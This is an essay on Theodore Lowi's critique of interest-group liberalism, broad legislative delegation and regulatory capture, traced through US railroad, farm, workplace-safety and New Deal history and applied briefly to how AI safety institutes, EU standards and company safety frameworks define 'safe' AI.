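# Interest-group liberalism, broad delegation and regulatory capture in AI oversight

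## Legislatures, agencies and organised interests

Interest-group liberalism is the belief that government should share its authority among the organised groups most affected by each policy. The American political scientist Theodore Lowi coined the name in the 1960s, as a criticism. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of it in 1971. Both ideas concern what happens after a legislature passes a law that leaves most of the decisions to others. They bear on artificial intelligence because governments now oversee the most advanced AI systems largely through testing agreements, technical standards and company promises, all of which AI companies help shape.

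### Delegation

Legislatures pass laws, called statutes, but seldom carry them out themselves. They give that work to agencies, which are government bodies with a permanent staff and a defined field, such as aviation or medicines. Many statutes also leave the agency to decide part of what the law requires. This grant of authority, whether to an agency or to some other body, is called delegation.

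In a rulemaking, an agency writes general requirements that bind everyone in its field. US federal agencies usually publish a draft, invite comments from the public, and issue a final rule with their reasons. An agency may also make policy gradually by deciding individual disputes, as a court does.

Standards bodies are organisations, mostly outside government, in which engineers, companies and sometimes consumer groups or officials agree on technical specifications, such as the dimensions of a plug or the test a helmet must pass. Companies can ignore a standard until a legislature or agency gives it legal effect.

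Legislatures delegate partly because they lack expertise. Few elected members know much toxicology, but they can fund an agency that hires toxicologists. They also lack time, and an agency can amend a rule when a technology changes without waiting for a new statute. A less creditable motive is avoiding blame. A member can take credit for voting for "safe" drinking water, while the agency gets the complaints when it sets a limit that costs a town money. Vague wording also lets members who disagree vote for the same bill. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these motives led to a vague clause, since the same wording serves all of them.

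In *An old debate renewed*, the political theorist William Galston (2007) describes the difficulty that delegation leaves for officials. Many different rules would be consistent with the statute, so the statute cannot help them choose. Legislatures have tried to guide that choice by prescribing procedures, including public participation, and many statutes instruct regulators to act "in the public interest", but officials who have followed every procedure still have to choose a rule.

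### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The railroads were the first American industry to be federally regulated. After the Civil War they were private and unregulated, and on short routes they often had no competitors. They gave rebates to large shippers, while farmers, who shipped too little to bargain, paid more. In the 1870s the Granger movement, which began by providing services to isolated rural communities, gained control of legislatures in the West and South and passed laws regulating the railroads. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877, but in 1886 it struck down an Illinois law on railroad pricing and reserved the regulation of interstate commerce to Congress. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887 with support from both parties. Pressure groups from every region also backed it, according to the National Archives' history of the *Interstate Commerce Act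 (1887)*.

Parts of the Act were precise. A railroad could not charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, under similar conditions. It had to print its rates in large type, keep them in every depot and give ten days' notice of an increase. But Congress gave no figure for the rates themselves and no method for finding one, writing only that all charges "shall be reasonable and just".

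Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to apply these words. The President appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three could come from one party, and nobody who worked for a railroad or owned stock in one could serve. Congress had evidently considered industry influence, at least in the form of direct financial ties.

Any person, firm or trade society could complain to the Commission, which forwarded the complaint to the railroad. The railroad could make amends or answer in writing. If this did not settle the complaint, the commissioners investigated, published findings of fact and, where they found a violation, ordered the railroad to stop, to pay for the harm, or both. If the railroad refused to obey, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce the order. The court took the Commission's findings as true unless the railroad disproved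 them. It could then issue an injunction and fine a railroad that defied the injunction up to $500 a day.

One dispute shows the whole sequence and where it failed. Freight bureaus organised by merchants in Cincinnati and Chicago complained about the rates to southern cities. The railroads had their own organisation, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. In May 1894 the Commission found the existing rates unreasonable and ordered new maximums for eight destinations. For the highest class of freight from Cincinnati to Knoxville, it applied the "reasonable and just" standard by setting a maximum of 53 cents per hundred pounds, about 30 percent below the 76 cents that its lawyers said the railroads were charging.

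The railroads did not comply, and the Commission sued. In May 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* that the Commission had no power to set rates. Counsel for the Commission had argued that no one could order a carrier to be reasonable without deciding what was reasonable, and that an order that stopped short of this would be only "a moral lecture". Justice Brewer wrote that Congress could have set rates itself, given that power to a commission, or left the companies to set their own rates under the common-law duty to be reasonable. He found nothing in the Act to show that Congress had given the power to a commission. He considered it a judicial act to decide whether a past charge was reasonable, but a legislative act to prescribe a future one, and he noted that states that wanted their commissions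 to prescribe rates had said so explicitly.

The commissioners had worked for a decade assuming they held this power, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case. Congress expressly granted it in the Hepburn Act of 1906. The act also gave the Commission's rulings the force of law, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hepburn Act*. But Congress still set no standard for a reasonable rate, as the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* notes. Four years later, in *ICC v. Chicago, R.I. & Pacific Ry. Co* (1910), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the Commission could prescribe rates and limited judges to deciding whether it had stayed within its constitutional powers. It had taken 23 years to settle that the commissioners would decide what "reasonable" meant, with shippers and railroads arguing before them.

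Congress had already gone further on one point of safety and given the decision to the industry. Brakemen stood between freight cars to couple them by hand, which was dangerous when the drawbars (the bars that join the cars) sat at different heights. In the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, Congress authorised the American Railway Association, a body of railroad companies, to choose a standard height within ninety days. The Commission would announce the result, and would choose a height itself only if the Association failed to. The Association chose 34½ inches above the rail for an empty car on standard-gauge track, with a drop of up to three inches under load. From July 1895, railroads could not use cars that did not comply in interstate traffic.

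A railroad later challenged this arrangement as an unconstitutional handover of lawmaking power, in a suit over the death of a brakeman named George Taylor. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the objection in a few lines in 1908. It also held that a railroad with non-compliant cars could not defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. A rule that an industry writes is therefore not necessarily weak. But drawbar height was an easy case, because companies that exchanged cars needed a common height anyway. The episode is little evidence of how the Association would have weighed its members' costs against their workers' lives.

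### Pluralism

By the mid-twentieth century, American government contained many agencies like the Commission, each surrounded by organised groups. The leading defence of this arrangement was pluralism, the theory that policy does and should result from competition and bargaining among such groups.

David Truman gave this view its fullest statement in *The Governmental Process* (1951). He argued that people organise when some change disturbs their interests, and that their success disturbs others, who organise in turn, until the pressures reach a rough balance. The Grangers, freight bureaus and association of carriers in the railroad case fit this pattern well. Truman thought two things would keep any one group from dominating the government. First, most people belong to several groups whose aims conflict, so a group that pushes too hard begins to divide its own members. Second, people with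 shared interests who have not yet organised might do so if provoked, which gives officials a reason to consider them in advance.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl argued that majorities rarely decide particular policies, even in democracies. Instead, elections and party competition increase the number and variety of minorities that leaders must take into account. On this view, the difference between democracy and dictatorship is roughly the difference between government by many minorities and government by one.

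The evidence came from New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl, in *Who Governs?* (1961), asked who rules a city where nearly every adult may vote but wealth, knowledge and access to officials are unequal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the city's assessed property. Dahl wanted to know whether the people who led in one resource also led in the others. Before 1840, a small elite had held the wealth, the education, the pulpits and the public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth, and later politicians from immigrant families, who had little money or standing, won office because voters liked them. Dahl called the result "dispersed inequalities". He also found largely different people in charge of each field of decision he examined, including urban redevelopment and the schools.

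His conclusion was measured. He wrote that the city was far from an oligarchy but also a long way from political equality. He also studied only one city, and a finding about who influences its school board does not carry over easily to a federal agency that deals with one industry year after year.

Pluralism had real attractions, and Lowi's later attack is hard to understand without them. It described politics as reporters and officials saw it. It did not depend on well-informed citizens, and voting studies of the period had found few of them. Many political scientists of the 1950s and early 1960s had also given up on "the public interest" as a standard. According to Galston, they did so because they wanted a science of facts without values, had absorbed a philosophy in which calling a policy good for the public only expressed a liking for it, and had watched dictators justify repression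 in the name of the good of the whole. If there was no single public good to discover, competition among groups offered a substitute, and many hoped it would do for politics what market competition did for the economy.

The theory also made delegation seem safe. It implied that if every serious interest has an organisation and the organisations check one another, an agency with a vague statute can consult them all and settle on a policy that balances their demands, with a result about as fair as anything the legislature could have written. According to *Enlarging the Administrative Polity*, a history in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, postwar thinkers concluded that judges, who belonged to the least pluralist branch of government, should largely leave the agencies alone.

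The pluralist argument rests on the claim that groups check one another. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson noted that many scholars believed this and gave a reason to doubt it. Members of a large group benefit from its political victories whether or not they helped to win them, so they have little reason to help, and large groups with a common interest may never organise. This is a problem for Truman's account, because a policy may disturb many people who know about it but are still absent when the bargaining starts. Lowi, by contrast, objected that pluralists had turned a description of bargaining into a justification for it.

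### Three arrangements for AI

Legislators and officials who deal with AI use "safe" much as Congress used "reasonable" in 1887, and most of the detail comes from elsewhere.

Some AI oversight comes from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to block a model's release. Britain set up the first in 2023. The British and American institutes have tested models before release largely by agreement with the companies that developed them.

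Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system is presumed to comply with the law if the company follows harmonised standards. A European standards body writes these standards at the EU's request. For general-purpose models, the EU uses a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups.

Companies' own commitments cover much of the rest, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Leading developers have promised to publish and follow safety frameworks, in which each company states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

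The merchants of Cincinnati could at least take their complaint to a commission, which after 1906 could respond by setting a binding rate. For AI, it is less settled who decides what "safe" means when the law does not define it.

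## Lowi's account of how vague statutes lead to bargaining

Lowi thought that when a law leaves a word like "safe" open, organised groups usually settle its meaning by negotiating with the agency in charge. Lowi (1967) made the argument in an article, *The Public Philosophy*, expanded it in a book, *The End of Liberalism* (1969, revised 1979), and was still defending it in *Law vs. Public Policy* (2003), a lecture to law students at Cornell. He objected that American liberals had built a large government and then given away its authority. He was a liberal himself and did not object to the government's size.

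### A justification for a larger government

The United States had fewer than 0.5 federal civil servants per thousand citizens in 1800, 2.7 in 1900, 7 in 1940 and 13 in 1962, excluding the armed forces. Lowi argued in the 1967 article that between the Civil War and the Great Depression, almost every policy dispute was also a dispute over how large the government should be. Anyone who wanted Congress to regulate railroads had to explain why Congress should deal with railroads at all. The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, had settled this argument in favour of active government by 1937. Politicians kept using the old slogans about big and small government, but they no longer needed them to justify a new programme, and they had no agreed principle for deciding what the programme should do.

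In Lowi's account, interest-group liberalism filled the gap. Its adherents were liberals in that they expected government to do good on a large scale, and they took agreement among the affected groups as the sign that it was doing so. Lowi thought their assumptions were convenient. They assumed that a group's leaders speak for its members, although research on unions and trade associations had given reasons to doubt this. They also adopted the pluralist assumption that organised groups check one another, and added that government should help to create a group where one is missing. That left officials to hear the groups and ratify their agreements.

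Interest-group liberalism is close to pluralism, but Levine, in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, describes pluralism as a theory and interest-group liberalism as the regime that tries to put it into practice, with the added aim of strengthening the weaker parties. Politicians seldom used either name. In the 1960s they used terms such as "partnership" and "creative federalism", according to the reviewer for Time's *Books* pages. Lowi's own description, "parceling out public authority to private parties", was harsher.

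### Policy without law

Lowi used "law" in a strict sense taken from John Locke, who wrote that a legislature must govern by standing laws that people know in advance. He used "policy" to mean whatever the government actually does. He called government action "policy without law" when it has official force but no general rule behind it. In such cases, the legislature has authorised somebody to act without deciding what they should do.

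In the 2003 lecture Lowi traced how the distinction between law and policy faded. The American founders wrote about law and hardly used the idea of public policy. Around 1900, political scientists began to define policy as the expression of the state's will, and by the middle of the century they treated the two words as synonyms. Lowi thought that "policy" won partly because it sounded better in a democracy, where "law" sounds commanding and fixed but "policy" suggests something that people can still take part in and revise. The word also helped agencies avoid the accusation that they were making law, a power the US Constitution gives to Congress. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld regulations by the Secretary of Agriculture that carried criminal penalties, reasoning that the Secretary was only filling in the details of a statute.

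As the vocabulary changed, statutes became less specific. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned specific abuses, such as overcharging for short hauls, and even its vague word "reasonable" had some meaning inherited from the common law. In 1914 Congress told the new Federal Trade Commission to prevent "unfair methods of competition" without listing them. By the 1930s Congress was stating little more than aims. The Federal Communications Commission was to license broadcasters who served the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Department of Agriculture was to keep up farmers' incomes, keep prices reasonable for consumers and serve the public interest, although the goals of high farm incomes and low food prices conflict.

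In 1933, Congress let trade associations write "codes of fair competition" for their own industries under the National Recovery Administration. Lowi called this the most extreme case of handing sovereignty to groups. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1935.

The change matters because outsiders can prove a violation only when the statute sets a specific rule. A shipper with two printed price lists could show that a railroad had broken the short-haul rule. A listener who thinks a radio station fails to serve the public interest has no such rule to cite, and can only try to persuade the commissioners. The station's owners will be trying to persuade them too, and they have more at stake and a lawyer in Washington. Lowi called vague statutes "instructions to administrators", a phrase he took from the economist Friedrich Hayek, although he rejected Hayek's suggestion that legislatures cannot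 make just rules.

Lowi's history describes a real but uneven trend. Congress wrote some detailed statutes after the 1930s, and its 1887 railroad law had already left the central question open.

### The four steps

Lowi's pattern runs as follows.

1. A law states a goal without a rule. The step begins with a public demand for action and legislators who cannot agree on a remedy. They settle on an aim that nobody opposes, such as safety or fair prices, and give the rest to an agency. The agency now has authority and a budget but no instruction on how to choose between one outcome and another. If the legislature writes the operative rule itself, the pattern does not start.

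2. The agency bargains with organised groups. Its officials have an open mandate, and they need information, cooperation and political support. The groups with permanent staff can offer all of these. They read every draft, send evidence and appeal against decisions they dislike. The result is a set of terms that the groups in the room can accept. Consultation alone is too little to count here, since an official may listen to everyone and then decide against them. A bargain requires that the agency gives something up to get the groups' consent.

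3. The bargain becomes policy. The agency issues the agreed terms as a regulation, a licence or a standard, or it lets the group's own representatives run the programme. A private agreement thereby gains public force, although no legislature has voted on it. An agreement that the government neither enforces nor relies on would stop short of this point.

4. The beneficiaries defend it. Firms, members and officials now depend on the arrangement. They support the agency when its budget or powers come under threat, and they resist any attempt to move the programme elsewhere. New legislation then starts from the existing terms. Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism*, calls the resulting relationship clientelism: agencies become captives of the groups they serve, and further policies tighten the groups' hold.

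This sequence can occur without anyone acting corruptly. The legislators want to act on a problem, the officials want workable rules, and the groups know more about the subject than anyone else. That makes the pattern hard for the participants to notice. It also means that a company's meeting with an agency establishes very little by itself, and the later steps need separate evidence.

### Agriculture

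Farming was Lowi's leading example. He wrote that it is "where the distinction between public and private has come closest to being completely eliminated". Libecap's *The Great Depression and the Regulating State* (1998), an economic history of farm regulation, opens with that line.

Grain prices fell sharply in 1921, and farmers who had mortgaged their land could not meet the payments. Their organisations, including the American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Grange, lobbied throughout the decade for government help in raising prices. The Depression made their demands more urgent, and in 1933 Congress passed the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which raised prices by restricting supply. To apply a national limit on the wheat crop, somebody had to decide how many acres each farmer could plant.

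The government gave much of that work to farmers. In every farm county, farmers elected committees from among themselves to interpret and administer the rules on marketing and conservation (Brake, *To Preserve Our Farm Program*). Brake writes that this participation gave the federal programme much of its support and legitimacy. Neighbours knew the land better than officials from Washington did, and farmers were more likely to obey a limit that other farmers had set.

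By the mid-1960s Lowi counted ten such self-governing systems in agriculture, including those for price supports, soil conservation, farm credit and advice to farmers. Each had its own local committees or boards, Washington office and supporters in Congress. A Secretary of Agriculture who wanted to shift money or duties from one system to another had to confront all three groups.

Libecap's figures show how much the Department of Agriculture and farmers came to have at stake. The department had about 20,000 employees through the 1920s, 86,000 in 1939 and more than 120,000 by the late 1960s, while the number of farms fell. Its share of federal civilian spending rose from under 6 percent in the 1920s to more than 18 percent in 1935, and stayed well above the old level after the Depression ended. The department's own staff helped to draft the laws that enlarged its role. Domestic wheat prices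 also rose relative to the world price, which Libecap measured using the price of Australian wheat. Farmers received the benefits the programme had promised, and consumers and taxpayers paid for them.

The groups did not always win. In 1953 the Secretary of Agriculture changed how farmers elected the committees, set term limits and put an office manager in each county to do the daily work. This set off a struggle for control of the programme that lasted into the 1960s. An elected administration could evidently push back against the farmers' committees, but it did not get rid of them. Elected county committees still existed in the department's Farm Service Agency when Galperin (2020) studied them in *The Life of Administrative Democracy*.

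### Workplace safety

In Lowi's agricultural example, an interest group ran the programme. His book also describes an agency that adopted rules private bodies had already written, which is closer to how governments now use technical standards.

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 to give workers "safe and healthful working conditions". It did not define "safe", and science alone could not settle the meaning, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and at what cost. For the first two years, the Act directed the Secretary of Labor to adopt existing "national consensus standards" as binding rules, without the usual public comment. Bodies such as the American National Standards Institute had written these standards as advice, largely through committees that included companies, insurers and engineers.

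The new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted more than 4,000 provisions in the spring of 1971, weeks after the Act took effect. This turned advice that companies had been free to ignore into law. The bargaining had taken place earlier, in private committees whose members did not know that they were writing law. According to Levine's summary of Lowi's discussion, standards adopted this way may be too lax, or they may shut out competitors who do things differently.

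What followed only partly fits the pattern. Many employers, especially small ones, did not see themselves as beneficiaries. They hated the rules, some of which prescribed such things as the shape of toilet seats, and OSHA revoked about 900 provisions in 1978. The limits on exposure to chemicals lasted longer. OSHA had adopted about 400 of them through the same shortcut, mostly from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists published in 1968. When it tried in 1989 to tighten or add limits for several hundred substances, industry groups sued, and so did the main union federation, which thought some of the new limits were too weak. A federal appeals court threw out the whole package in 1992, and most of the limits from 1971 remain in force. The slowness of US rulemaking probably did as much to preserve these private standards as any group's defence of them.

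### Three costs

Lowi charged interest-group liberalism with three kinds of harm. He called the first "the atrophy of institutions of popular control". The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (1990), explained that this happens because administrators' relations with groups determine how they use their discretion, and popular choice has little influence. Voters can punish a member of Congress at the polls for supporting a bad rule much more easily than for leaving the rule to an agency. Few citizens can follow dozens of separate agency proceedings.

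The second harm is privilege, both old and new. Once the government recognises a group as the voice of an interest, that group gains an advantage over rival organisations and over dissenters among its own members. In the farm programme, the Secretary of Agriculture appointed state committees above the elected county ones. According to *Agriculture and the Negro* (1967), a law review article, no Secretary had put any of the South's 266,000 Black farmers on a state committee by 1964, and only two Black southerners joined state committees in the next three years. So although farmers governed the programme, white farmers decided which farmers counted. Lowi found something similar in urban renewal. As Time summarised his account, Congress had meant to revive city life, but developers and local authorities used the public money to demolish Black neighbourhoods and crowd the residents into ghettos.

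The third is resistance to change. Anyone who wants to alter a bargain needs the consent of those who benefit from it, or enough political force to act without it. Congress eventually mustered that force in agriculture with the Freedom to Farm Act of 1996, which ended the New Deal's acreage limits and its price supports for grain. But grain prices were at record highs, so farmers would have received almost nothing under the old formula, and the Act gave them guaranteed payments instead. The regulations for peanuts, sugar and dairy products survived. If Congress failed to pass a permanent law by 2002, farm policy would revert to the statutes of 1938 and 1949.

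Lowi thought bargaining could undermine legitimacy, meaning a decision's claim to be accepted by the people who lose by it. He considered this more serious than inefficiencies such as high food prices and programmes that outlive their purpose. People will often put up with a decision they dislike if it follows from a rule that their representatives made in public and that applies to everyone. People who were absent when a bargain was struck have no such reason to accept it. They can see only that those present did well out of it. On this view, even an efficient bargain may lack legitimacy.

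In 1967 Lowi found it paradoxical that American government had become more democratic and was doing more for its citizens than ever, yet more of them doubted its right to act. He predicted that sharing out authority would win agreement in the short run and make this crisis worse. In the 2003 lecture he proposed a working definition of illegitimacy as the distance, found in every institution, between its formal rules and what really happens. He also quoted Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French observer of American democracy, who held that formal procedures protect the weak because they slow the strong down. Informal dealing favours whoever has the best connections, even though it seems friendlier.

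Public trust in the federal government fell steeply in the years after Lowi's article, but this is weak evidence for his explanation because those years also included the Vietnam War, Watergate and high inflation. He offered no test to separate the effect of delegation from the effects of these events. His claim about legitimacy is better read as a judgement about what citizens have reason to accept than as a finding about why trust fell.

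### Who takes part in rulemaking

Lowi built his case from selected programmes, which may have been the worst examples. Later researchers measured who takes part when US agencies write rules and whether the rules change in response.

In their 2011 article *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules limiting toxic air pollution. They searched the agency's records for each stage of a rule's development, including the period before the EPA published a draft. The law requires no public notice during that period, and earlier researchers had largely ignored it. On average, the records for a rule showed 84 informal contacts with industry before the draft appeared and 0.7 with public interest groups. After the drafts were published, industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent.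 On about half of the rules, public interest groups sent none. Most of the significant changes the EPA made between draft and final rule weakened the requirements.

Contact between an agency and companies does not by itself show that the companies influenced a rule. The EPA needed to know what particular kinds of factory released, and the companies had the measurements. Agencies also expect lawsuits, so officials have reason to talk to likely plaintiffs early. And a draft may be stricter than its authors expect the final rule to be, in which case they would have planned for some weakening.

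In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked at influence more directly. They studied more than 30 rules from agencies in the labour and transport departments, and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each comment asked for more regulation than the draft rule, less, or the same, and then compared the drafts with the final rules. Businesses had sent 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups about 6 percent. Yackee and Yackee found that the final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters had asked for, but found no comparable movement towards what other commenters wanted.

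These were mostly routine rules that attracted little public attention, where organised interests would be expected to do best, and the results may differ for rules that get wide news coverage. Marissa Golden had also reached a more cautious conclusion in 1998, after studying eleven rules at three agencies. Businesses sent at least two thirds of the comments on every environmental and road safety rule in the sample, but far fewer on the housing rules, and Golden found no consistent tilt in their favour. Agencies seldom made large changes for anyone, and when commenters disagreed, agencies tended to side with those who supported the draft. However, the sample was small, and Golden too looked only at what happened after the draft was public. If agencies make the important concessions earlier, industry may have got its way even when the final rule hardly differs from the draft.

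The three studies support a narrower claim than Lowi's. When US agencies write ordinary rules, they hear mostly from the industries concerned, and at least sometimes they adjust the rules to suit those industries. But none of the studies shows that vague statutes are the cause, and the air pollution rules suggest that other things matter too. Congress had written that part of the Clean Air Act in unusual detail in 1990, listing 189 pollutants. For most kinds of existing plant, it required limits at least as strict as the average that the cleanest 12 percent had achieved. Industry still had more than a hundred times as many early contacts as public interest groups. A precise statute narrows what the parties can bargain over, but it doesn't give the public a paid representative at the agency. It can also make officials more dependent on companies' data, because they have to work out what the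 cleanest 12 percent emit.

### Objections to the diagnosis

An early review in the *Canadian Journal of Political Science*, *Le pluralisme* (1971), made two criticisms of Lowi. The first was that he blamed the wrong people for the ideology he described. Its adherents celebrate organised groups, ignore everyone else, trust that the groups' demands will harmonise and appeal to the public interest. The review argued that scholars who explained politics by group pressure believed hardly any of this. Truman, for example, took account of unorganised interests and doubted that the whole nation shared any interest.

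The criticism is largely correct about the scholars, and Lowi knew some of it already. He observed in a footnote to the 1967 article that many group theorists denied the public interest altogether. His best defence is that he was writing about a belief that guided officials, and officials can take a comforting lesson from a theory that does not contain it. Advisers to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson did write that government should promote partnership and countervailing power. This supports his account of what policymakers believed, but it does not show that they learned it from political scientists. They may well have come to the belief on their own because it was convenient.

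The review also objected that the New Deal followed an old American habit of sharing out power among organised minorities. There is good evidence that the practice is older than the New Deal and did not depend on the public philosophy of the 1960s. In 1893 Congress let the railroads' own association set the height of drawbars. In 1929, four years before the New Deal, it created a Federal Farm Board whose eight members represented the major commodities, and gave it $500 million to lend to farmers' cooperatives.

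The strongest reply comes from Libecap's count of federal farm laws. Congress passed more than 650 of them between 1884 and 1970, only about a tenth of them before the New Deal. Nearly 80 percent of those early laws provided public goods or aid, such as controlling livestock disease or inspecting meat. Between 1933 and 1939 Congress passed 130 more, almost twice as many as in the preceding fifty years, and over 60 percent of these restricted supply or raised demand to lift prices. The proportion was about the same for the roughly 450 laws passed from then until 1970. A group that helps run a campaign against cattle disease gains little at anyone else's expense, but one that helps decide how much wheat the country may grow has power over its members' incomes and other people's grocery bills.

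So the New Deal greatly increased what a group could gain from a share of public authority, although groups had held such shares before. Libecap classified laws by their purpose and did not record who administered them, so the count cannot show that farm groups' control grew at the same rate. The earlier sharing also poses some difficulty for Lowi's explanation. If Congress was already handing decisions to organised producers in 1893 and 1929, while politicians were still arguing fiercely about the size of government, the end of that argument cannot have started the practice. It probably made the practice easier, because politicians no longer had to defend each new grant of authority as an exception.

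## Clear legal rules as Lowi's remedy, and the case for delegation

To remedy policy without law, Lowi proposed a return to law in Locke's sense, which he called juridical democracy. Legislatures would enact clear general rules, and agencies would apply them by formal procedure. He introduced the idea in the last chapter of *The End of Liberalism* and based his next book on it, according to *Liberalism and Juridical Democracy, or What's Interesting About Interest Group Liberalism* (1990). Informal policy would still exist, but Lowi thought people should tolerate it only as "the servant of the formal rule of law".

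Lowi would have limited federal action to matters on which Congress could write "a clear and authoritative rule of law", a phrase that Wilson quotes in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy*. Taken literally, this limit would end some programmes, because Congress cannot always agree on a rule and sometimes nobody knows enough to write one. Wilson compared Lowi with Albert Dicey, a British legal scholar who opposed administrative law partly because it would let the welfare state grow. Lowi did not share Dicey's aim of restraining the welfare state. He wrote in a 2009 letter to the Ripon Forum that his purpose was "to make each law real law".

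### Lowi's reforms

Lowi wanted to start with the courts. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its constitutional power to make law. The Supreme Court had struck down statutes on this ground in the 1930s and then stopped. Lowi wanted it to resume doing so and to strike down any delegation that lacked clear standards for carrying it out. The judges would send the matter back to Congress rather than write the missing rule themselves, and legislators who expected this would have a reason to settle the question while drafting.

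Agencies would then turn their remaining discretion into general rules, early in a programme's life and through formal procedures. An agency that works case by case can give each company slightly different terms, and outsiders cannot see the policy until the agency has made many decisions. A general rule is public from the start, so members of Congress who dislike it can change the statute before firms have built their businesses around it. Organised groups would still press for favourable terms, but any concession a firm won would also apply to its competitors.

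Lowi also proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, under which the law creating each agency would expire after five to ten years. As the date approached, Congress would have to review how the agency had used its power and codify the best of its rules in a new statute. With a ten-year term, the 1887 law requiring "reasonable" railroad rates would have come up for review in 1897, the year the Supreme Court ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set rates.

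Lowi kept this proposal in the 1979 edition under the name "sunset", which the reform group Common Cause had popularized. He complained in 2009 that the idea had lost its substance as it spread. Reformers used expiry dates to make government smaller and more efficient, whereas he had wanted better-written laws.

Farm policy is a discouraging case for Lowi's remedy because it shows that an expiry date makes legislators revisit a law but does not ensure that they decide clearly. Congress usually passes farm laws that last about five years, so it has to return to the subject regularly, as Lowi hoped, but the farm organisations return too. In 2002 Congress brought back payments that rise when crop prices fall, six years after the Freedom to Farm Act had ended them.

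The case for expiry dates is stronger where a field changes quickly. In *Delegation and Time*, which Adler discusses on Reason's website, Jonathan Adler and Chris Walker argue that broad delegations create a problem of time as well as accountability, because an agency may apply an old statute to problems that the legislators who passed it never considered. Richard Pierce's published response addresses whether Congress has the capacity to keep its statutes up to date.

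### The codes of fair competition

The precedent Lowi most wanted to revive came from the New Deal. In June 1933, with about a quarter of American workers unemployed, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Section 3 of the Act offered something both to business owners, many of whom blamed ruinous price-cutting for the slump, and to unions, which wanted shorter hours and minimum wages.

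A trade association could draft a code of fair competition for its industry and submit it to the President. If he found that the association represented the industry and that the code was not designed to promote monopoly, he could sign it, with any changes he wanted. The code then bound every firm in the industry, including firms that had never joined the association. Violating a code was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $500 for each day of violation.

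Small businesses, workers and consumers all formally had a place in the associations, according to Teaching American History's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corporation v. United States*. But Schoenbrod (2002) writes in *Politics and the Principle that Elected Legislators Should Make the Laws* that committees of regulated businesses and unions played the pivotal role.

The cotton mills submitted the first code. It banned child labour and set a minimum wage and a 40-hour week. It also stopped mills from running their machines for more than two 40-hour shifts a week, which held down output and supported prices. The President approved more than 500 codes in under two years.

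The Live Poultry Code of April 1934 covered New York City and the surrounding area. It set a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour and, for most employees, a 40-hour week. It also required "straight killing", under which butchers buying from a slaughterhouse had to take chickens as they came from the coop instead of picking out the best. A federal court convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, on 18 counts of violating the code and one of conspiracy, as the Supreme Court's *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935) records. Ten of the 18 counts were for letting customers choose their own birds. Others concerned wages and hours, false reports and missing city inspections. One concerned the sale of an unfit chicken, and the dispute became known as the "sick chicken case".

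The Schechter brothers argued that Congress had given away its power to make law. On 27 May 1935 all nine justices agreed in *Schechter Poultry v US*. The Supreme Court held that Section 3 of the Recovery Act "supplies no standards for any trade, industry or activity". Congress had prescribed no rules of conduct itself and had authorised others to write codes that would. The government pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, whose power over "unfair methods of competition" was also vague. Chief Justice Hughes replied that the Commission had to issue a complaint, hear evidence and make findings that a court could review, while the Recovery Act required none of this. He also wrote that letting trade associations enact whatever laws they thought good for their own industries would be a delegation "unknown to our law". The President's approval did not make the codes valid, because Congress had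 given him almost no standards for judging them.

Justice Cardozo wrote a separate opinion, which Justice Stone joined, according to the Federalist Society. Cardozo did not oppose delegation in general. In January 1935 the Supreme Court had struck down another section of the same Act because Congress had declared no policy or standard to guide the President. That section let him ban shipments of oil produced above state quotas. Cardozo alone had dissented, because the section gave the President one specific choice. But the codes could cover anything an industry did, and he called them "delegation running riot".

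The case is a less clear precedent than Lowi's use of it suggests. The Court also held that Congress had no power over wages and hours in a local slaughterhouse, so the convictions under those rules would have been overturned even if the delegation had been valid. The Act also had a two-year sunset clause and would have expired three weeks after the decision.

Coglianese (2019) counts only one other case in which the Court held a delegation to private parties unconstitutional. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with representatives of most miners, set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The majority objected that some firms would be regulating their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum coal prices that a government commission could approve, reject or change, and the Court accepted this arrangement in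 1940.

### Who should make the hard choices

Schoenbrod, one of Lowi's strongest allies, represented the Natural Resources Defense Council in lawsuits over the Clean Air Act before he became a leading critic of delegation. He imagines Congress making it a felony to endanger public health, safety or welfare, and leaving the Attorney General to list the forbidden acts. He expects that people would be outraged, yet many of them accept nearly the same wording when the acts are emissions and the official runs the EPA. Schoenbrod traces the difference to the early twentieth century, when reformers believed that experts could find the correct policy by scientific method. But Congress is still delegating a political choice, because scientists often disagree, and even a firm result about a pollutant does not settle how much the public should pay to reduce it.

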